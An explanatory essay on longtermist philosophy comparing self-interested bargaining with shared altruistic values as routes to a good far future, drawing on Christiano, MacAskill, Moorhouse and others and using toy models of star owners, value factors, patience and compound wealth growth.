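# Gains from Trade and Shared Altruistic Values as Routes to a Good Far Future

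## What are the two routes to a good far future?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that effects on people in the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermists point out that if humanity survives, most people who ever live will probably live in the distant future, perhaps around other stars. Some longtermists expect that future to be good because self-interested people will make deals that benefit everyone who takes part, while others expect altruists to hold power and use it well.

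In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) distinguished two routes to a good future. In the bargaining route, decision-makers want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and end up with a world that is good to live in. Christiano would count that world as good too, because his values roughly match the bargainers' combined preferences. In the altruism route, some future people have altruistic values broadly like his own and use their influence to make the world valuable. Much of the later work on the question comes from Forethought, a research organisation where the philosopher William MacAskill works.

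Christiano had noticed that many of his practical disagreements seemed to depend on which story people took more seriously. People who believe in bargaining care about whether markets and governments work, while those who believe in altruism care about what future people will value. He rarely saw anyone discuss the choice between the stories, and when people did, they tended to argue about political ideology instead of facts. One reader of the essay asked why he looked only at what might make the future good. Christiano replied that someone who wants more economic growth will ask what drives it, to learn what to contribute to, and that the same reasoning applies to wanting a good future.

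### One galaxy, settled twice

Suppose a galaxy has a hundred billion usable stars and a million owners, each with a hundred thousand stars. (The numbers are round and serve only as illustration.)

In one version, every owner is self-interested and trades with the others. One loves big cities and swaps her remote stars for a few near the centre. Another pays his neighbours to keep his night sky dark. All the owners jointly pay for courts and a common defence. Each owner also wants company and brings in a million companions, which makes about a trillion happy people in total. Most of the stars go unused because no owner needs them.

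In the other version, the owners are altruists. They want each star to do the most good for the beings who might live there, so they settle ten billion people around every one, all as happy as the companions in the first version. That makes 10²¹ people, a billion times as many as in that version.

The self-interested owners made every deal that could benefit two of them, and nobody cheated. But the people who might have lived around the dark stars had no part in the bargaining, because people who do not exist have nothing to offer. Bargaining leads to a good world to the extent that the world's value lies in the bargainers' own lives or in things they happen to want anyway. If each owner had wanted as many descendants as possible, they would have filled their stars for selfish reasons.

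On both routes, people's choices would make the future good. The altruists aim at a good world, while the self-interested owners aim at good lives for themselves, and any good that comes to others is a by-product. A commenter under the 2013 essay suggested another route, in which evolution tends towards goodness without anyone directing it. Another commenter replied that evolution does optimise, but not for goodness.

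### Good by whose standard

The altruists' galaxy is a billion times better by the "roughly aggregative values" that Christiano says he holds, on which a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who judges a world by how well its people live on average would call the two galaxies equally good, and would have little reason to prefer one route over the other.

Both of these judges assess impartial value, which is how good an outcome is when the welfare of every being counts, wherever and whenever it lives. A happy year in a distant galaxy a million years from now counts as much as the same happy year on Earth today. Impartiality doesn't determine how to add up the years, and the two judges disagree about that.

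None of this requires objective moral facts. The essays from Forethought often refer to "the correct moral view", but MacAskill (2025) explains in *Introducing Better Futures* that readers who do not believe in one can substitute the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. The question is then whether the future will go well by those preferences.

How much of the galaxy an owner wants for herself depends on whether her preferences are linear or saturating. With a linear preference, twice the resources are twice as good, however much she already has. Selfish preferences can be linear. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), the owners of distant galaxies can fill them with simulations of themselves, and they value each further simulation as much as the one before. A saturating preference can be almost completely satisfied with limited resources,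 as hunger can with a few good meals a day. For example, if an owner with a saturating preference has *r* stars, her satisfaction might be *r*/(*r* + 1), on a scale from 0 to 1. One star takes her to 50%, nine stars to 90%, and 99 stars to 99%. If she owns a hundred thousand stars, the remaining 99,901 together add less than one percentage point. An owner with linear preferences who gave up the same 99,901 stars would lose 99.9% of what she wants.

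Time matters as well as quantity. Patience means giving later outcomes nearly as much weight as earlier ones. A patient owner will leave a star untouched for a million years if waiting lets it support more life. Lock-in is an early decision or event that fixes who holds power, or which values prevail, for a very long time, and it may leave later generations little to decide. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives the example of a dominant world power that trains an advanced AI system to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the system in many places, and checks later versions against the original. He takes his definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who call a feature of society locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has shrunk a great deal. Under this definition, society can keep changing after a lock-in, as long as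 the range of possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller.

### Surviving, and the quality of what follows

Both routes assume that a civilisation will exist to bargain or be generous. MacAskill therefore splits the value of the future into two factors. Surviving, *S*, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century, which could result from extinction or a permanent loss of control, for instance to AI. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The overall expected value is *S* × *F*, and the choice between the bargaining route and the altruism route concerns *F*.

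In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure *F* on a scale where extinction is 0 and a "best feasible" future is 1. A best feasible future is as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles. For example, a future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A mostly-great future is one with a value of at least 0.5.

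That is a high bar on some views. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so if value is linear in resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve only one twenty-billionth of the possible value. But for someone who cares only that people are happy and free, a rich and peaceful solar system might be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion, that most wonderful-looking futures fall below the bar, is not intuitively obvious. Anyone who accepts it should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that sound marvellous. Readers who would reject that gamble have some reason to doubt the conclusion, or to think that, by their values, extra resources eventually add little.

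MacAskill illustrates the split with *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%, which he says is close to what he believes. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. If someone removed all risk to survival, it would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If someone instead made every surviving future as good as feasible, it would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. In general the ratio of the two gains is

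*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*),

which comes to 361 when *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%. The ratio compares only the size of the two problems. MacAskill thinks it may well be harder to make headway on flourishing, and for that reason he stops short of calling it the higher priority.

The ratio also depends heavily on *F*, which nobody can measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that MacAskill once put it below 1%, moved close to 10% after he came across the arguments about convergence and trade, and settled at 5–10% after analysing them in more depth. An estimate is uncertain if a few philosophical arguments can move it tenfold. But those arguments, like Christiano's two stories, are about who will hold power in the future, what they will want, and whether they will trade.

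### Christiano's two questions

Christiano says that which route matters more depends on how prominent altruism will be in the future, and on how much value altruists create with their resources compared with what selfish people create with theirs. He spends most of his essay on the first question, and expects a good deal of altruism because he thinks patient people gain influence over time. He calls his answer to the second "mostly vague hand-waving".

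A little algebra, which is not in his essay, shows how the answers combine. Let *a* be the share of all resources that altruists control. Let *k* be the value that they create per unit of resources, divided by the value that selfish people create per unit, with both measured by the judge's own standard. If each group uses its resources separately, the altruists' share of the total value is

*ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*),

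and this exceeds one half when *k* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*. Altruists with 10% of the resources account for most of the value if *k* is above 9. With 1% they need a *k* above 99. Christiano guesses that altruists would be responsible for most of the value even with 1%, so he is committed to a *k* of at least that size.

In the galaxy example, *k* is a billion, so even a very small group of altruists would do more good than everyone else combined. If *k* is close to 1, selfish people do about as much good as altruists, and the bargaining route is enough however few altruists there are. Christiano argues that *k* should not fall below 1, because altruists who saw that another way of life did more good could adopt it. How far *k* is above 1 depends on who is judging. For someone who judges by average welfare, *k* in the galaxy example is 1 rather than a billion.

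### The mixed route

The formula treats *a* as fixed, but trade could change it. An owner who is 99% satisfied with 99 stars might sell the rest for very little, so altruists who start with a small share could end up with a large one. This suggests a mixed route, in which some people aim at the good and trade with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if such futures are a narrow target, though only under the right conditions.

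Moorhouse and MacAskill call the target narrow, meaning that few of the futures open to humanity would be mostly great unless people deliberately worked towards the best outcomes. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of five independent factors (perhaps including happiness, freedom and diversity), each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only about one in a thousand reaches 0.48. Because the factors are multiplied, a single bad one is enough to ruin a future that is excellent in every other way. If the value of a future were instead the average of the five factors, the typical future would score 0.5. Multiplication is at least plausible for some pairs of factors, such as how many people there are and how well they live.

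If the target is narrow, people who pursue only their own interests would hit it only by a remarkable coincidence, which counts against relying on the bargaining route alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that most powerful people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it, as the strongest form of the altruism route requires. The mixed route requires only a small minority to aim at the good, as small as about one in a million when people are weighted by their power, provided that this minority puts most of its resources towards the good and can bargain with the others.

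MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, and a peaceful, happy and free civilisation in the Milky Way would satisfy them almost completely. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much welfare in the universe as possible. The two groups agree that the majority will get the Milky Way and the minority will get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group then gets a future it considers nearly as good as possible. In exchange, the minority can offer things that matter more to the majority, such as its own holdings close to home or goods available soon.

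The majority gives up little in the deal because its preferences saturate. If its members had linear preferences, they would want the other galaxies too, and the minority would find it much harder to get them through trade. The mixed route can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shape of preferences. If only a handful of people hold power, none of them may have the right moral view. And anyone who can credibly threaten to harm others can extort people who care about their welfare.

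## How good would a future made by self-interested bargaining be?

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that we get our dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker look after their own interests, not because they are benevolent. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend his point to economic history. Most people have pursued wealth for themselves and their families, and very few for the world. Yet the world is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because cooperation can benefit both sides, whether they are neighbours or nations. If people also came to see what is really good for them, the same process might keep improving their lives until the future was close to the best it could be.

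### Why cheap bargaining uses up every mutual gain

Suppose one star owner runs a bright beacon that is worth 60 to him, while his neighbour would pay up to 100 for a dark sky. If the law lets him shine it, she can offer him 80 to switch it off, and each comes out 20 ahead. If the law gives her a right to darkness, he will offer at most 60 for permission, and she will refuse. The sky goes dark either way, and the law only determines whether she has to pay him. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1960 about nuisances such as smoke and noise. When rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will make every deal that benefits both sides, whoever holds the rights initially.

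Markets can do something similar for millions of people who never meet. Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market produces a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem holds only if people always want a little more of something, nobody is big enough to move prices, and buyers and sellers know what they are trading. There must also be a market for everything anyone cares about, including side effects like the beacon's light and goods that will exist only in the distant future. No real economy meets all of these conditions. A future one might come closer, since Forethought expects superintelligent delegates to find deals at very little cost.

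An efficient outcome can still be bad. If one person owned every star, that would be Pareto efficient, because nobody else could gain without the owner losing something. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* explains what else bargaining needs to produce high total welfare. Suppose a plan would give one person 10 units of welfare and take 4 from another. The loser will refuse unless the winner compensates him. If she transfers 5 units to him, she ends up 5 ahead and he ends up 1 ahead. This works if they have similar power, meaning that each can turn a unit of their own welfare into about one unit of the other's. But suppose the loser is 100 times richer, so that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to the winner. If she gave up her whole gain, he would receive only about 0.1 units. He needs at least 4, so he would refuse, even though the plan would raise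 total welfare.

Purely selfish bargainers have one advantage. They sign only deals that benefit them, so any deal signed by everyone affected must raise total welfare. This isn't true of people who care about some others but not all. In an example from the same essay, two parents love their child as much as themselves but don't care about each other. A toy would raise the child's welfare by 10 units and lower each parent's by 9. Each parent ignores the other's loss and counts a net gain of 1, so they agree to buy the toy, and the family's total welfare falls by 8. The essay's guess is still that more caring would usually make things better.

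Growth also makes bargaining more attractive compared with fighting. The engineer Eric Drexler coined the word "Paretotopia" for a future that is far better than the present for nearly everyone, and he argues that people have more reason to cooperate when there is much more to share. Take an owner with saturating preferences, whose satisfaction with *r* stars is *r*/(*r* + 1). If she has 50 stars, seizing another 50 would add about one percentage point. If she has 50,000, seizing another 50,000 would add only a thousandth of a point, which is hardly worth a war. (An owner with linear preferences would double what she has in both cases, and might still be tempted.)

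### Is most harm only a by-product?

A deal can benefit everyone who signs it and still hurt somebody else. West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, gives a reason to think that technology will remove most such harm. West once expected the future to be bad, largely because of farming. Americans kill about ten billion farmed land animals a year for food, most of them raised in cruel conditions, and technology had made those conditions worse. Farmers used to have to let chickens outside to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins let them keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds so tightly that each has about two thirds of a sheet of paper to stand on.

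Over lunch in 2014, an acquaintance changed West's mind by arguing that people are lazy rather than evil. Nobody wants chickens to suffer, and they suffer only because the easiest way to produce tasty food harms them. When growing meat without an animal becomes easier, the lazy choice will also be the kind one, just as trucks replaced the mules that people used to beat. People will also pay a little to avoid cruelty. Some buy slave-free chocolate, while no large group pays extra for chocolate made by slaves. As kind options become easier, even a little goodwill should lead people to choose them more often.

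The argument works only if suffering is rarely useful, and several readers doubted that. One suggested that if a player wanted a realistic historical game, the easiest way to make it might be to simulate a world full of conscious characters. Another suggested that suffering may be related to learning, though West replied that this would be surprising. Others questioned the account of human motives. Rebuilding chicken houses to give each bird less room took work, so "greedy" may describe the farmers better than "lazy". One reader thought that the cultured meat movement began with people who were worried about animals. If so, altruists deserve some of the credit for a change that West attributes to convenience.

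Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, raised the most important objection to the bargaining route, which is that if people eliminate suffering by eliminating consciousness, they eliminate happiness too. West answered that futures with alien values would then be roughly neutral, so any chance of a future with human values makes the expected value positive. Tomasik thought alien values were perhaps more than 80% likely and that such a future would have about a 50% chance of being bad, which makes the chance of a bad future at least 40%. Even if West is right, producing meat without animals and farming without slaves only moves the future from bad towards neutral. Someone who adds up welfare would call the future mostly great only if it also contained a great deal of happiness, and the argument from laziness gives no reason to expect that.

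### Those with no place in the bargain

Farmers, shops and shoppers all gain from cheap chicken. The chickens lose, and because they own nothing, they can't pay people to stop the way the stargazer paid her neighbour. People kill some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering may well outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare to date. That depends on how much chickens can feel, which nobody can measure well. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, the centuries of growth that provide the best evidence for the bargaining route may have left the world no better overall.

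The history of moral progress offers less comfort than one might hope. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, many groups won better treatment because their members protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this. Digital minds might not either, if their designers make them so that they never complain and even enjoy serving. A self-interested owner has an obvious reason to want such servants. (It is a hard question whether their lives would be bad. Someone who thinks that welfare consists in getting what one wants might see nothing wrong with them.)

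People who do not exist yet can't complain or strike either, and rich societies have not been keen to create them. The fertility rate in the United States fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if it had stayed at four or above, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could count the missing people as an enormous loss, though most parents would not. Parents had fewer children while the country grew much richer, which is some evidence that wealth alone does not lead people to create as many happy lives as they can.

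A government could try to account for those left out of the bargain. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* proposes taxing people who harm those they can't trade with, at the price the victims would have paid to avoid the harm. By the same reasoning, the state should subsidise parents, because a worthwhile life benefits the child and a selfish parent ignores that benefit. Both policies would correct the bargain, but selfish voters would have no reason to support a tax on behalf of chickens, or of minds that never complain, so the tax depends on somebody already caring about the victims.

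Creating more minds would not be enough to make the future good if those minds were not happy. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano worries about a future in which almost all resources go to automation that experiences nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Self-interest would not lead such minds to change themselves, because they would not be seeking happiness. He sees no law of nature that requires productive people to be happy. He knows several people who believe that productive people are morally valuable whether or not they are happy, and accepts that his argument may not apply to those who hold this view.

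### How narrow is the target?

If bargaining went very well, and people cared a little about animals too, the result might resemble what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, they admit that their intuitions strongly favour this world over a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years, but they argue that those intuitions are mistaken.

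They begin with flaws that the inhabitants of a happy world might never notice. People might leave most galaxies empty because nobody alive would gain from filling them, or use up resources quickly when they could make them go further by waiting. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Money and health improve a life today on almost any theory of welfare, but an advanced civilisation could build minds that feel constant bliss and have no knowledge or friends. If only the quality of experience matters, as hedonists think, a civilisation that declined to build such minds might waste most of its potential, whereas if knowledge and friendship are valuable in themselves, a civilisation that filled its galaxies with them would waste most of it.

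Bargainers will tend to fix the flaws that affect them. In the toy model where value is the product of five independent factors, suppose that bargaining raises three factors to 1 but leaves the other two to chance because they concern only beings outside the bargain. The average future then scores 1/4 instead of 1/32, and about 15% of futures are mostly great instead of fewer than one in a thousand. This is a large improvement, but most futures would still fall short of that. A defender of bargaining could also reject the assumption that the factors are independent, since wealth and good government may help with all of them. If all five factors always had the same value, the average would be 1/6, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great even without bargaining.

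A reader's commentary, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, finds a different fault in the model. Its factors never fall below zero, although a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife across the universe could be worse than none at all. The commentary also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average value would almost vanish. (If the factors are independent, 67 are enough to push it below 10⁻²⁰.) Nobody knows how many factors there are, so we can't use the model to estimate how often a single flaw would ruin an otherwise excellent future.

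Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that does not depend on a list of flaws. They call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if only a narrow range do. Views on which value is linear in resources are fussy, because a mostly-great future would have to use most of the reachable galaxies in nearly the best way. An upper limit on value could let even a small civilisation get close to the best, but not if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small change a smooth curve relating value to resources is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice.

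The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit, and *g* such systems have a value of *g*/(*g* + 1). Humanity settles 10²² systems, and just one of them is as bad as each of the others is good. If we apply the formula to the good and bad systems separately and then subtract, the good systems are worth almost 1 and the bad one subtracts 1/2, so the future is worth just under 1/2 and narrowly misses being mostly great. If we subtract the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, even a billion bad systems would make no noticeable difference. This last view is easygoing, and a bargained future could easily be mostly great on it.

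Moorhouse and MacAskill find the easygoing view implausible, partly because it lets a tiny change make a huge difference to how good the future is. If a million galaxies full of good things exactly offset a million galaxies full of bad ones, the future is no better than extinction, but adding one star system of common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. This is strange, but so is valuing good and bad separately, because a single miserable star system then cancels half the value of 10²² happy ones. Readers who find the second result harder to accept have some reason to remain easygoing, and so to expect more from bargaining.

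In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he answered readers' questions, Moorhouse discusses an easygoing view on which someone needs only their own part of the universe to go as they want, and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant. He considers this kind of view less tenable than it first appears, though "not totally doomed". He also warns readers not to picture a low-scoring future as barren, since common-sense utopia might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than people have enjoyed so far.

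### Could self-interest succeed without aiming at the good?

Reaching a narrow target can still be likely. Hardly any of the ways to shape metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This is Forethought's main reply to the narrow-target argument, and it helps the altruism route and the mixed route, where somebody aims at the good. But animals also evolved wings, more than once, without anyone aiming at flight, because flying helped them to reproduce. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point with a ship's crew who don't care about the island they are sailing to but reach it because they want to be paid. For self-interested people to reach a mostly-great future, something has to connect their interests to the good, as wages connect the sailors to the island.

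They describe two assumptions under which there might be such a connection. The first is that the best world is the one with the most total welfare. The second is that goodness is a property of conscious experiences, and that people who have a good experience come into direct contact with its goodness, which makes them more likely to believe it is good. If both are true, people who want only the best for themselves may discover which experiences are most valuable by having them, and come to agree about this. They would then seek the same experiences an altruist would want to create. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in both assumptions, but think nobody should be at all confident in either.

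The exception might fail even if both assumptions hold. The best experiences may be so alien that no present-day person could have them, just as a bat could not know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interest gives people no reason to create experiences that only someone else can have. People might also refuse, perhaps reasonably, to turn themselves into machines for producing pleasure, even if pleasure is all that matters for their welfare. Finally, an owner with saturating preferences would want no more than a few stars, however good her experiences were, so the exception seems to require people who want ever more bliss for themselves, through longer lives or more copies of themselves.

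Self-interested people might also produce good things as means to other ends. Almost anyone with a large project will acquire knowledge and build impressive things, and these may be valuable in themselves. But people usually produce less of something if they want it only as a means. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well-read is useful to him. Alice will probably end up with far more books.

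### How much more value would altruists create?

We can estimate the value of a future made by self-interested bargaining using *k*, the ratio of the value altruists achieve to the value selfish people achieve with the same resources. Suppose a judge considers value linear in resources, and altruists who controlled everything would reach a best feasible future, with a value of 1. Selfish people who controlled everything would then reach a value of 1/*k*, so a future made only by self-interested bargaining would be mostly great if *k* were 2 or less.

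Christiano's guess about altruists with 1% of the resources holds only if *k* is above 99, in which case a wholly selfish future would achieve at most about 1% of what was possible. Smaller shortfalls can produce a ratio that large because they multiply. If selfish owners create a tenth as many people per star as altruists would, and each person has a tenth as much welfare, *k* is 100.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer another reason to expect a large *k*. They think value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, like wealth or the sizes of cities, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. Suppose one use of resources in a thousand yields 1,000 units of value and every other use yields 1. Altruists who find the best use get 1,000 units, while people who choose at random get about 2 on average, so *k* is about 500. Selfish people would look for good experiences for themselves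 rather than choose at random, and the better they are at finding them, the smaller *k* becomes.

There is little direct evidence for the fat tail. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far below 99. Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky both wrote that they would give up years of life for a short time in ecstasy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill, who quote them, say this was probably hyperbole. Minds very different from ours might have a much wider range of intensity, but nobody has observed such a mind.

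The number of people is a better reason to think *k* is large, at least if we judge futures by total welfare, because selfish owners may leave nearly all their stars empty, as in the galaxy example. But if the owners have linear preferences and fill their stars with happy copies of themselves, *k* might be close to 1.

Christiano is also more hopeful about what people want for the distant future than about everyday self-interest. If bargaining succeeds, he expects a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, by his own standards, and probably not a thousand times worse. If non-altruists act on such preferences, *k* is about 10, and altruists would need more than 1/11 (about 9%) of the resources to account for most of the value.

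A large *k* makes altruists more important and the future worse. If altruists control a share *a* of the resources and nobody trades, the value of the future is

*a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*,

again on a scale where altruists with all the resources would reach 1. For altruists with 1% of the resources, the results are:

| *k* | Altruists' share of all value | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00 |
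| 10 | 9% | 0.11 |
| 99 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.01 |

If Christiano's guess is right, a future in which altruists keep 1% of resources and nobody trades achieves at most about 2% of the possible value, even though the altruists create most of that value. To do much better, altruists would have to gain a larger share or persuade others to use their resources differently.

The table assumes that selfish people create some value on balance. If they do net harm, as they might with factory farming on a cosmic scale, the altruists' share of the value is no longer a meaningful figure. Altruists with 1% of the resources would have to do 99 times as much good per unit of resources as everyone else did harm to bring the total up to zero.

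## Will people who care about the far future come to hold most of the power over it?

Altruists who control 1% of the world's resources can do a limited amount of good, but Christiano expects their share to grow without anyone having to convert or defeat anyone else, because he thinks patient people gain influence over time while impatient people lose it. His median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present. He thinks many people are "essentially mistaken" to expect that, without an extraordinary effort to prevent it, competition will erode empathy until only the ruthless remain.

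### Why selection might favour patience

Among people who plan well, competition gives selfishness no advantage over altruism, because people need to survive and hold resources whatever they want from the distant future. Suppose one settler wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she starts creating happy people straight away while he expands unchecked, she will soon have very little to work with. So she will claim and defend stars first, as he does, and create happy people later. Alternatively, the two could agree to limit their expansion.

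Competition works against people who care little about the future, because they use up what they have. Christiano argues that patient investors earn higher returns and eventually accumulate much of the wealth. He also suggests that people who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence it, and that someone who cares what government will look like in 100 years will use her political influence for that, while her rivals use theirs to win current political disputes.

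These advantages accumulate only if each generation wants what the previous one wanted. If people could choose their successors' values exactly, those who cared most about the future would put the most effort into shaping it, and so would their successors. Christiano thinks the most influential values in a thousand years would be those of people who today care what happens then. Wishes about one's own near future would die out, leaving preferences about society over the longest timescales. He calls this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future", though he adds that something might block the process indefinitely.

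### Why it has not happened yet

Christiano accepts that he has to explain why billions of years of evolution have produced hardly anyone who plans for the next thousand years. Part of his explanation is that animals don't work backwards from a distant goal. A rabbit's hunger, fear and sex drive lead to more rabbits without the rabbit planning for that. When no creature can plan far ahead, selection favours those with an immediate urge to do whatever leads to growth. He sees something similar in organisations, where those that value expansion for its own sake grow aggressively, while those that would expand only as a means to something else find it harder to choose expansion.

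Christiano also thinks people are bad at passing on their values. Parents can't choose what their children will care about, so every generation starts with a fresh set of values. To last, a foundation has to hire new staff, who slowly pull it back towards the values of the population it hires from. He expects machine intelligence to make its biggest difference here, because its makers might be able to set the values of the next generation directly.

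The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming*, stresses that planning far ahead is hard. Foragers planned for little longer than a hunt. It took a lot of cultural selection before farmers could plan for a year, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans a few years ahead but fail badly at much longer ones. Hanson expects competition to keep favouring longer views until what he calls "Long View Day", when the dominant actors plan for the distant future. He thinks bringing that day forward could be one of the most important things people can do, and that it requires little coordination, since any nation, religion or firm that learns to plan further ahead benefits itself.

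If Hanson is right, people who care about the year 3000 will not have much influence over it until they also learn which plans work. He suspects the main obstacle is poor accountability. A failed five-year plan may ruin the planner's career, but a fifty-year plan may not be proven wrong until the planner's career is over. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to reward good long-term forecasts, but few people have tried them over long periods.

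### The thrifty and the improvident

Economists have studied the financial part of the argument since at least 1928, when F. P. Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. If a family plans well, the value it places on spending one more pound changes at a rate of ρ − *r* per year, where ρ is the rate at which it discounts future enjoyment and *r* is the interest rate. With interest at 4%, a family that discounts at 2% will save and grow richer, so an extra pound will matter 2% less to it each year. A family that discounts at 6% will run down its capital and borrow, so an extra pound will matter 2% more to it each year. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

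He used "bliss" to mean an income beyond which more money adds nothing. His thrifty families stop saving once they reach it, and every family with a discount rate below the interest rate can reach it too. Without that ceiling, the most patient families would keep saving until the interest rate fell to their own discount rate, and even slightly less patient families would then be running down their capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this result in 1980, in which the most patient households own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

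Ramsey also considered people who care nothing about their heirs. The patient ones save when they are young, then buy annuities and die with nothing. Patient people as a group still own more than impatient ones, but their share does not grow from one generation to the next. It can keep growing only if a family or an institution outlives its members and keeps their aims.

A simple example shows how long this might take. Suppose a patient group has 1% of the world's wealth and everyone earns 5% a year. The patient group reinvests everything, while the others spend a fifth of their returns, so their wealth grows by 4%. Each year the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's increases by a factor of 1.05/1.04, or slightly less than 1%. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the group will own half of all wealth after

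ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 480 years.

Starting with 1% of the wealth, the group will own 10% after about 250 years and 99% after about 960. The starting share has surprisingly little effect on the time needed. A group that started with a millionth of the wealth, ten thousand times less, would need only three times as long to reach half.

Small, repeated losses matter much more. Over a 30-year generation, the group's higher growth rate multiplies the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's by about 1.33. If the heirs to a quarter of the group's wealth abandon its aims in each generation, the loss cancels this gain, and the group will still have about 1% of all wealth after a thousand years.

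In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow over the generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a large war or a spendthrift heir reduces it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour complement each other. For example, extra hammers are worth less without enough hands to use them, and they make the available hands more valuable. So when the rich saved more, they raised other people's wages and lowered their own returns. If machines could do all the work, capital would no longer need labour. Trammell and Patel think inequality would then probably keep increasing until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors controlled all the galaxies.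 Their forecast does not depend on those investors being altruists.

### Philanthropists who wait

Some altruists hope to use patience deliberately. Philip Trammell, the economist who co-wrote that essay, has argued that philanthropists can do more good by investing their money and spending it later. He helped develop a fund based on this idea. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), it started with $1 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and had a goal of $100 million. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own roughly $16 trillion. If their wealth grew at 4% a year, a $100 million fund growing at 5% would need about 1,250 years to catch up.

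A patient funder can be influential without owning much of the world's wealth if few others fund the same cause. If a perfectly patient funder and an ordinary one start with equal amounts of money and support the same narrow cause, Trammell roughly estimates that the patient one should start spending after about fifty years, when it will be much larger than the other. A patient funder that aims to increase human consumption in general would have to wait until it held a large fraction of global wealth before spending, which might take about a thousand years. Trammell notes that it would probably never reach that point, even though waiting would still have the highest expected value.

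The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours raises further worries in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. Humanity might destroy itself before a patient philanthropist's fund spends anything, or future people might be so rich that the money can do little for them. The fund might also lose its money to war or confiscation. If the combined risk of extinction and confiscation is 0.1% a year, the fund has a 62% chance of lasting 480 years, but if the risk is 1% a year, the chance is below 1%. Of these two risks, only confiscation favours impatient people over patient ones, because it takes most from those who have saved, whereas extinction would leave nobody with any wealth.

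### Patience in the service of what?

Forethought agrees that saving and having children may favour altruists, who can help more people by putting off their own enjoyment. But patience can serve almost any aim. An egoist who expects to live for a million years, and cares about the last year as much as the next, is as patient as any altruist. So is a believer who wants his creed to last forever. It might even be right to care less about later outcomes, in which case selection for patience would favour people who are wrong about how much the future matters.

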